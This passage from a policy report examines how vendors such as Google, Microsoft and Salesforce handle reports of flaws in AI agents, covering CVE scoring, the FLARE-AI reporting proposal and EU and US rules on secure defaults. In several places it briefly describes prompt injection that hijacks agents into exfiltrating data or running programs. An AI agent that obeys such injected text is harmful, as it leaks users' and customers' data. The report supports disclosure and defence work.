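| Google, AI products | October 2025 | Changes to a victim's account or data, or theft of data | $15,000, according to SecurityWeek |

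A vendor can acknowledge a flaw and still decline reports of it, as Google did with its coding tool Antigravity. In November 2025, Willison wrote that Google's bug bounty page listed data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as "known issues", which Google was working on but paid no reward for reporting. His post also includes an account from someone whose report Google had marked as intended behaviour. Willison suggested that, until a fix arrived, users give coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

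Some of the flaws in Google's Antigravity were older than the product. Google had paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of Windsurf, another coding tool. Johann Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025 and found that they still worked in Antigravity, as he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Google began to document the problems publicly only after researchers had started reporting them. Rehberger guessed that Google's security team had been caught off guard.

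A later report about the same tool went much better. Pillar Security told Google on 6 January that an attacker could get past Antigravity's Secure Mode, a stricter setting for cautious users. CyberScoop reported that Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty. Pillar had shown that a protection didn't do what Google promised, which is harder to call intended behavior. Salesforce made a similar distinction when it assigned CVE IDs for tools that ignored Salesforce's own permissions.

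### OpenAI, Anthropic, Salesforce and ServiceNow

Piao and colleagues counted Anthropic, Microsoft and Google among nine vendors that actively support AI reports. Anthropic told researchers that it would "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns". OpenAI excluded some model issues because, it said, they "cannot be fixed directly". That is a fair reason not to pay for every odd answer a model gives, but a weak reason to exclude reports of hijacked agents, since a vendor can often restrict an agent's tools without fixing the model.

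Anthropic and OpenAI both separate security flaws from other complaints to some extent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares their reporting forms. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through the bounty platform HackerOne and lets the reporter stay anonymous. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities, on Bugcrowd, and another for harmful content, and the two can overlap. A researcher reporting an agent that sends a customer a fraudulent message might reasonably wonder which form to use.

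Individual cases give the clearest idea of what Salesforce and ServiceNow count as a vulnerability. Salesforce's answer on PipeLeak and ServiceNow's on Now Assist resemble Microsoft's exclusion for misconfiguration, but Microsoft's exclusion applies to rewards. The Salesforce and ServiceNow answers also left customers without a CVE Record.

### Why Microsoft's scores for Copilot flaws differ

Microsoft has published several CVE Records for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The EchoLeak flaw scored 9.3 in 2025, while a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-24299, scored 5.3. Another 2026 record, CVE-2026-42824, covers SearchLeak.

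A gap of four points looks like a change of policy, but the scoring formula can produce it from a few answers about the attack. These are some of the results under CVSS version 3.1:

| What the attacker can do, and how easily | Score |
|---|---|
| Read all confidential data in one system, with no account and no help from a victim | 7.5 |
| The same, but the damage reaches a second system | 8.6 |
| The same again, and the attacker can also alter some data | 9.3 |
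| Read all confidential data in one system, but the attack is difficult and a user must take part | 5.3 |
| Read a limited amount of data in one system, with no obstacles | 5.3 |

The last two rows both score 5.3, but one describes a problem that could let a lucky attacker take everything, while the other lets anyone take a little at any time. A customer can't tell them apart from the score alone and would have to decode the string of abbreviations that accompanies it.

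None of the questions used to calculate the score covers whether the attack used a language model or whether an unsafe default made it possible. The descriptions don't help much either. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as AI command injection and ShareLeak only as information disclosure, so someone who searched the catalogue for "prompt injection" could miss both.

### Does a CVE ID help when the vendor runs the service?

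Public disclosure helps companies that install the software themselves, because they can check which version they have and upgrade. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building agents. A single document retrieved by an agent could be enough to start a program on the computer where the agent ran. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* lists the fixed versions as 1.39.4 for Python and 1.71.0 for .NET.

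Copilot Studio customers have no version to check. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) wrote that it updates its cloud services continuously, "often without customer action required". The flaw is usually gone by the time a record appears, so a security team with thousands of other records to read could reasonably ask why it should spend time on this one.

A patch doesn't bring back stolen data, so customers may still have to search their logs, warn the people affected and perhaps meet a legal duty to report. For this, the content of the vulnerability record matters far more than its number. A useful record would name the feature, the dates and the kind of log entry to look for. Microsoft's record for ShareLeak had none of this, and customers got the dates from the press.

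An ID has some value even when the description is poor. It gives other people a place to add what they know, as CISA did when it assessed how easily an attacker could automate ShareLeak. It also gives the researcher public proof that the vendor accepted the finding, and lets anyone count how often a product has had such flaws. But these counts make a vendor that publishes records for its hosted service look worse than one that fixes the same flaws quietly.

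A CVE ID for a hosted agent platform is useful mainly as a notice, and a detailed advisory without an ID could serve that purpose almost as well.

### The Model Context Protocol and who should get the ID

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard many agents use to connect to outside tools, but MCP has no single operator. In 2026 the security company OX Security considered part of the protocol's behaviour unsafe, while Anthropic called that behaviour expected. CVE IDs went to products built on the protocol rather than to the protocol itself.

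The CVE rule on shared technology requires affected products to share one ID if developers can't use the technology safely. Separate IDs for products affected through MCP therefore fit Anthropic's view that developers can use it safely if they take care.

Separate IDs help customers identify which product to update, but the next developer to build on the protocol can still make the same mistake. The dispute resembles the one over platform defaults, with Anthropic in the position of the vendor and developers who build on MCP in the position of the customer who should have known better. Expecting programmers to read a specification is fairer than expecting it of the furniture company's salesperson. A protocol change could also break products that Anthropic doesn't control, whereas Salesforce could change Agentforce by itself.

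### How disagreements end without a ruling

The formal dispute procedure can settle whether a flaw gets an ID, but many disagreements end in other ways. The cases so far suggest five outcomes, and one case can have several.

| Ending | Example | What customers get |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fixes the flaw without a public ID | Zenity's zero-click attack on a Copilot Studio agent | Protection, but no official notice to search for |
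| The vendor changes its documentation | Agent discovery in ServiceNow, known issues in Antigravity | A warning, if they read it |
| The vendor changes a default | Approval for emails in Agentforce | Protection from one route out |
| The researcher publishes without an ID | PipeLeak, SalesBleed | Details, from a company that may be selling something |
| The press takes up the story | PipeLeak | News of the flaw, and sometimes a quick response from the vendor |

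Changing the default is the most helpful fix for customers who never read security news, a group that probably includes most people who build agents without programming. Changing the documentation helps them least, though it takes little work and breaks nothing. With Antigravity, Google at least admitted publicly that something was wrong by listing known issues, and it said it was working on the problems.

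How a company responds to a report probably depends at least as much on the seriousness of the flaw and the ease of the repair as on press coverage. Salesforce announced its new approval default within hours of VentureBeat's article, but it may have had the change ready, since a company can't usually design, test and release one in an afternoon. Private reports also brought quick results in other cases. ServiceNow, for example, repaired BodySnatcher in a week, more than two months before anyone published it.

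### FLARE-AI and reporting outside the CVE programme

Some researchers want a way to report AI flaws that doesn't depend on whether each one counts as a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues presented the most developed proposal, FLARE-AI, in 2026, after reviewing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

One study found that people reporting flaws face a confusing choice of channels. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had any. Reporting forms ranged from seven fields (OpenAI's on Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). There was little sign that AI developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so a researcher with an attack that works on five models may have to fill in five forms.

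FLARE-AI replaces them with one. It accepts any "flaw", which the researchers define as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An unsafe default could qualify without anyone first deciding whose fault it is. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, could be used by someone with bad intentions, or involves child sexual abuse material. The third is there because possessing or sending such material can be a crime, so the system directs those reporters elsewhere.

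A researcher who found the furniture company's weakness before any thief did would answer no, yes and no. The form would then show questions about an attacker's possible methods and skip those about an actual incident. Only six fields are compulsory. The researcher could download the report and send it personally, or have FLARE-AI send it to several recipients, such as the model's developer, an incident database and the CERT Coordination Center, which handles flaws that affect many vendors. The report is in a format that other organisations' software can process, and Longpre and colleagues also designed it to work with CVE and CWE.

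Sending one report to several organisations could help keep a flaw from being forgotten if one vendor ignores it, but it wouldn't settle whether the flaw is a defect. FLARE-AI has no equivalent of a Root that can overrule a vendor, and the recipients don't have to act. The seven AI developers whose staff took part in the consultation included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Microsoft, Salesforce or ServiceNow, whose cooperation would matter most for flaws in agent platforms.

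Wider distribution also increases the risk that an unfixed flaw will leak, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could attract attackers. They reduce the risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting the reporter choose who receives them. They tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports about real flaws they had found before and pointed out confusing terms. They leave it to future research to determine whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

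Existing incident databases are a weaker substitute for CVE Records. Piao and colleagues examined 320 AI Incident Database entries involving vendors in their study and found that most public incidents concerned harmful or misleading content. Victims of a hijacked agent may not know what happened, and then nobody files an entry. A database of flaws can include a weakness before it causes harm, but only if the researcher knows where to report it and the vendor's terms allow the report.

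## What law and procurement rules require of default settings

Unlike a CVE ID or a bounty, a law or contract can oblige a vendor to ship a safer default and to pay for losses from a theft. An EU law requires secure defaults, but most of it doesn't apply until December 2027, and it probably excludes much of what hosted agent platforms do.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on defaults

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must supply these products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. CISA's Secure by Design guide makes similar recommendations, but following them is voluntary.

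The requirement applies from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 changed no dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), and in September NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave the date as December 2027. Products already on the market before the December 2027 deadline are exempt from most of the law unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A tool released earlier in 2027 with loose defaults could therefore keep them for years.

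The CRA doesn't define a secure default. Each manufacturer has to assess its product's risks and choose settings accordingly. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, but in July the Commission proposed extending the deadline for writing them by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

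The CRA also requires a product to be secure when people use it for its intended purpose or in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and the intended purpose is defined partly by the manufacturer's own advertising. A vendor that advertises agents for answering customers' messages could hardly claim that reading a stranger's text is an unusual use. The act also requires manufacturers to limit the ways attackers can get into a product and to reduce the damage from an incident. An email tool that accepts any recipient is hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce damage.

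The law is harder to apply to prompt injection. Manufacturers may not sell products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and the definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility". Read literally, this could ban every agent that reads outsiders' text, because nobody knows how to make a model immune. The Commission's non-binding guidance suggests a milder reading. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate all risk, but says they must reduce what remains to an acceptable level. If the available measures can't do that, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. It can't base the acceptable level on its own appetite for risk, commercial strategy or costs.

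This is close to the containment view. A manufacturer could sell an agent that strangers can sometimes mislead, but it would have trouble defending an open recipient field by arguing that a limit would deter buyers.

Manufacturers must also tell users about any foreseeable use that may create significant security risks. On an agent platform, connecting a customer database to a public form would likely count. But manufacturers are fairly free to choose how they give the warning, so it might be enough to include a paragraph in the instructions, which the furniture company's salesperson might never read.

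### Could a vendor call every agent tailor-made?

The CRA lets a manufacturer depart from secure defaults in a tailor-made product if the business user agrees. A vendor might be tempted to use this exception because every customer builds a different agent.

The argument looks weak. The law's introductory text limits the exception to products "fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user", where both sides have explicitly agreed to different contractual terms. The salesperson fitted the furniture company's agent to its purpose, while the vendor supplied the same platform and defaults to everyone. The salesperson also didn't agree to anything by leaving a setting unchanged.

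The exception would suit a supplier that builds an agent for one large company whose security team has asked for unrestricted email and agreed to it in writing. Vendors have this kind of informed choice in mind when they talk about shared responsibility.

### Why hosted platforms may fall outside the law

The CRA covers products, but not services that a vendor merely runs for its customers. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance bases this distinction on where the software runs. The CRA therefore covers an app installed on a phone but not a web application used only through a browser, unless that application supports the functions of a covered product.

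If the salesperson built the furniture company's agent in a browser and it runs on the vendor's servers, the CRA probably does not require the vendor to give it safe defaults.

The exception for supporting services could bring some platforms back under the law. The CRA treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. It gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control smart-home devices remotely. If a vendor offers a phone app for talking to agents, the app is a product and is useless without the agents, so a customer could argue that the law also covers the agent service. The vendor could answer that the furniture company's agent starts from a web form and has nothing to do with the app. The wording somewhat favors the vendor, since it covers remote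 processing only as far as the product needs it.

Self-hosted tools are more clearly covered, but only if someone sells them. Orrick explains that charging for open-source software places it on the market, while giving it away generally doesn't, even if the free "community version" is almost identical to the paid one. Two companies could therefore run nearly the same gateway with the same example administrator key, but only the paid version would have to be secure by default.

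Under this boundary, the duty falls more clearly on the makers of self-hosted tools, even though the researchers argue that hosted vendors are best placed to fix a default.

The EU regulates cloud services under the NIS2 Directive, which covers providers of medium size or larger. NIS2 requires them to manage security risks, but it has no direct equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on a product's default configuration.

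### What manufacturers have had to report since September

One part of the CRA already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the timetable:

1. Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
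2. Within 72 hours, it sends a full notification.
3. No later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available, it sends a final report.

The reports go through a single online platform to national incident-response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was live by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Manufacturers have a similar timetable for reporting severe incidents that affect a product's security, with a month for the final report. These duties also cover older products, including those they no longer support.

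The manufacturer must also warn affected users and tell them what they can do. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team may warn them instead. A rule like this would have helped Copilot Studio customers, who learned the dates of ShareLeak from the press.

But the reporting duty would not have applied to ShareLeak, even if Copilot Studio were a covered product. The duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, and according to the CRA, flaws found through good-faith research should not require a report. Capsule's and AppOmni's attacks were demonstrations. A vendor can therefore receive a working attack from a researcher, decide that it's a configuration matter, and have no duty to report it to the authorities until there is reliable evidence of malicious use.

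A vendor has to report a covered flaw once attackers are using it, even if the flaw has no CVE ID because the vendor refused one. The vendor could argue that the weakness lay in a customer's settings and not in the product, but the law's broad definition of a vulnerability makes that argument harder. Filing a report doesn't by itself increase a manufacturer's liability, which removes one reason not to report.

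Researchers can also report flaws, and Addleshaw Goddard says voluntary reporting is already available. Researchers whose reports a vendor has rejected can therefore take them to another official body. The authorities don't have to publish the reports they receive. ENISA adds a flaw to the European vulnerability database only after a fix or workaround exists and the manufacturer agrees.

### The new product liability directive

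The EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers who pays when something goes wrong, whereas the CRA mainly covers what manufacturers must do beforehand. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fits agents better than the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) in some ways. It treats software as a product however the vendor supplies it, including as a cloud service. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements. A vendor can't use contract terms to exclude this liability.

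The furniture company can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover the company's lost sales, its investigation costs or the staff time spent on apologies.

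The customers whose records were stolen can claim, but they would rarely have suffered damage that the directive covers, because it was designed for harm to people and their belongings. The thief copied their addresses and order histories without destroying anything, and a breach of privacy doesn't trigger liability by itself. Someone whose private photographs a hijacked agent had deleted would have a much better claim, but the typical harm from a hijacked business agent is a leak.

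### What CISA tells agencies about flaws without a CVE ID

The United States has placed requirements on software customers, at least within government. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies in the executive branch to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them postpone less dangerous ones. Private companies are encouraged but not required to follow it.

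CISA's *BOD 26-04* bases the urgency of each flaw on four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

Agencies had three days to fix six of eleven flaws that CISA added to its catalogue in late August and fourteen days to fix the other five, according to calculations in disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). Agencies have until 7 December, 180 days after the directive, to start meeting its deadlines, according to the schedule in GovCIO Media's *CISA Overhauls Federal Cyber Risk Model With New Directive*.

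CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE ID, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. Nobody publishes those answers for a flaw without an ID, so the agency has to find out about the flaw and assess it on its own.

The official data covered ShareLeak but not PipeLeak, although ShareLeak needed less work from customers. CISA published its answers for ShareLeak after Microsoft had repaired the service. PipeLeak had no ID, so CISA published no answers for it, even though an agency using Agentforce might have needed to switch on the approval step itself.

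On 25 August, CISA addressed this gap in an update to its guidance on the directive. "The CVE program is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities," it wrote, as quoted in *Policy Pulse*. CISA gave two examples of what the list omits: flaws in web applications, which often come from a "unique" configuration of a single service, and exploitable configurations of the systems that manage logins and identities. It said agencies "should still remediate" the web application flaws.

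*Policy Pulse* welcomed this as federal text that researchers can cite when an organisation dismisses a finding because it has no ID. That is fair, but the sentence comes from the Q&A accompanying the directive, and its "should" is weaker than the directive's deadlines.

The guidance helps researchers less in their dispute with vendors, because CISA tells the agency, which is the customer, to fix the configuration. CISA also defends the exclusions, calling them an important feature that keeps the CVE system usable. A vendor could quote that in support of the label "configuration-specific". But CISA was writing about unique configurations, whereas a default is chosen by the vendor and may be shared by thousands of customers. The guidance therefore doesn't contradict the CVE rule that insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities.

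Agencies can use procurement to pass some of the burden to contractors. The directive covers systems that another organisation runs on an agency's behalf, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. The directive doesn't bind contractors directly, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems. An agency could use that review to ask which of an agent platform's settings are open by default.

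### What a contract can settle

The contract between a business and its vendor often decides which of them bears a loss. Business software contracts commonly cap what the vendor has to pay, and the cap may be far below the cost of a large data theft.

Vendors' public guides, such as those in which AWS and OpenAI place responsibility on the customer, indicate how the vendors would read an unclear contract. But a guide binds a customer only if the contract includes it or a court uses it to interpret the terms. A clause that makes the customer responsible for "configuration" may not settle who is responsible for an untouched default, which could be seen as either the customer's configuration or part of the vendor's product.

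A buyer with enough influence can negotiate default settings before signing. It could ask the vendor to list every setting that lets an agent send data out, ship those settings turned off, and notify it if an attack on the defaults becomes known. From 11 December 2027, EU governments will have to take the CRA's security requirements into account when they buy products the law covers, and the CRA lets any public or private buyer demand more. A buyer can also write the same requirements into a contract for a hosted service. A buyer with less influence, such as a furniture company with one agent, would probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

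### Who would owe what after the furniture company's theft

Suppose the furniture company is in the EU and uses a hosted platform, and a stranger has stolen its customer records through the contact form. By default, the platform left the recipient field open and required no approval step.

The company's most urgent duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company is the "controller" because it decided why and how to use its customers' data. It normally has 72 hours after discovering the theft to notify the data protection authority, and it must tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Customers who suffered harm may claim compensation from it.

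The GDPR also requires a controller to ensure that, by default, its systems use only the personal data needed for each purpose. An agent that can open every customer's record to answer one person's question is hard to reconcile with that rule. The duty falls on the furniture company, even though the vendor designed the settings.

A vendor that handles personal data for a customer is a "processor" under the GDPR, and processors, like their customers, must take appropriate security measures. The company could argue that the vendor failed to do so by giving an agent that reads strangers' messages an email tool with no limit on recipients. The vendor would reply that it handled the data as the customer had instructed, and that the agent's settings were part of those instructions. That reply is strong for the database connection, which the salesperson chose, but weaker for the recipient field,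 which the salesperson left unchanged.

| Rule | What it means for the theft |
|---|---|
| GDPR | The company must notify the authority and perhaps its customers, and may owe them compensation. The vendor has security duties of its own. |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The vendor probably owes nothing, because the platform is a hosted service. |
| Product liability directive | The vendor owes the company nothing. A customer could claim only for injury or another listed kind of damage. |
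| Contract | The vendor owes whatever the terms provide, probably up to a cap. |
| CISA's directive | It doesn't apply to a private company. A US agency with the same agent should close the gap, with or without a CVE ID. |

The furniture company would therefore probably bear most of the loss, at least at first. It would have to deal with the authority and its customers straight away, then try to recover money from a vendor whose standard terms it had accepted.

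The company could more easily claim breach of contract if the platform's address check had been switched on but failed because of a coding error, since the vendor could no longer point to the customer's instructions. If the company had instead bought a self-hosted platform first sold after 11 December 2027, the vendor would have owed it a secure default under the CRA. A regulator could then order the vendor to correct the product, but the company would still need a contract or national law to get its money back.
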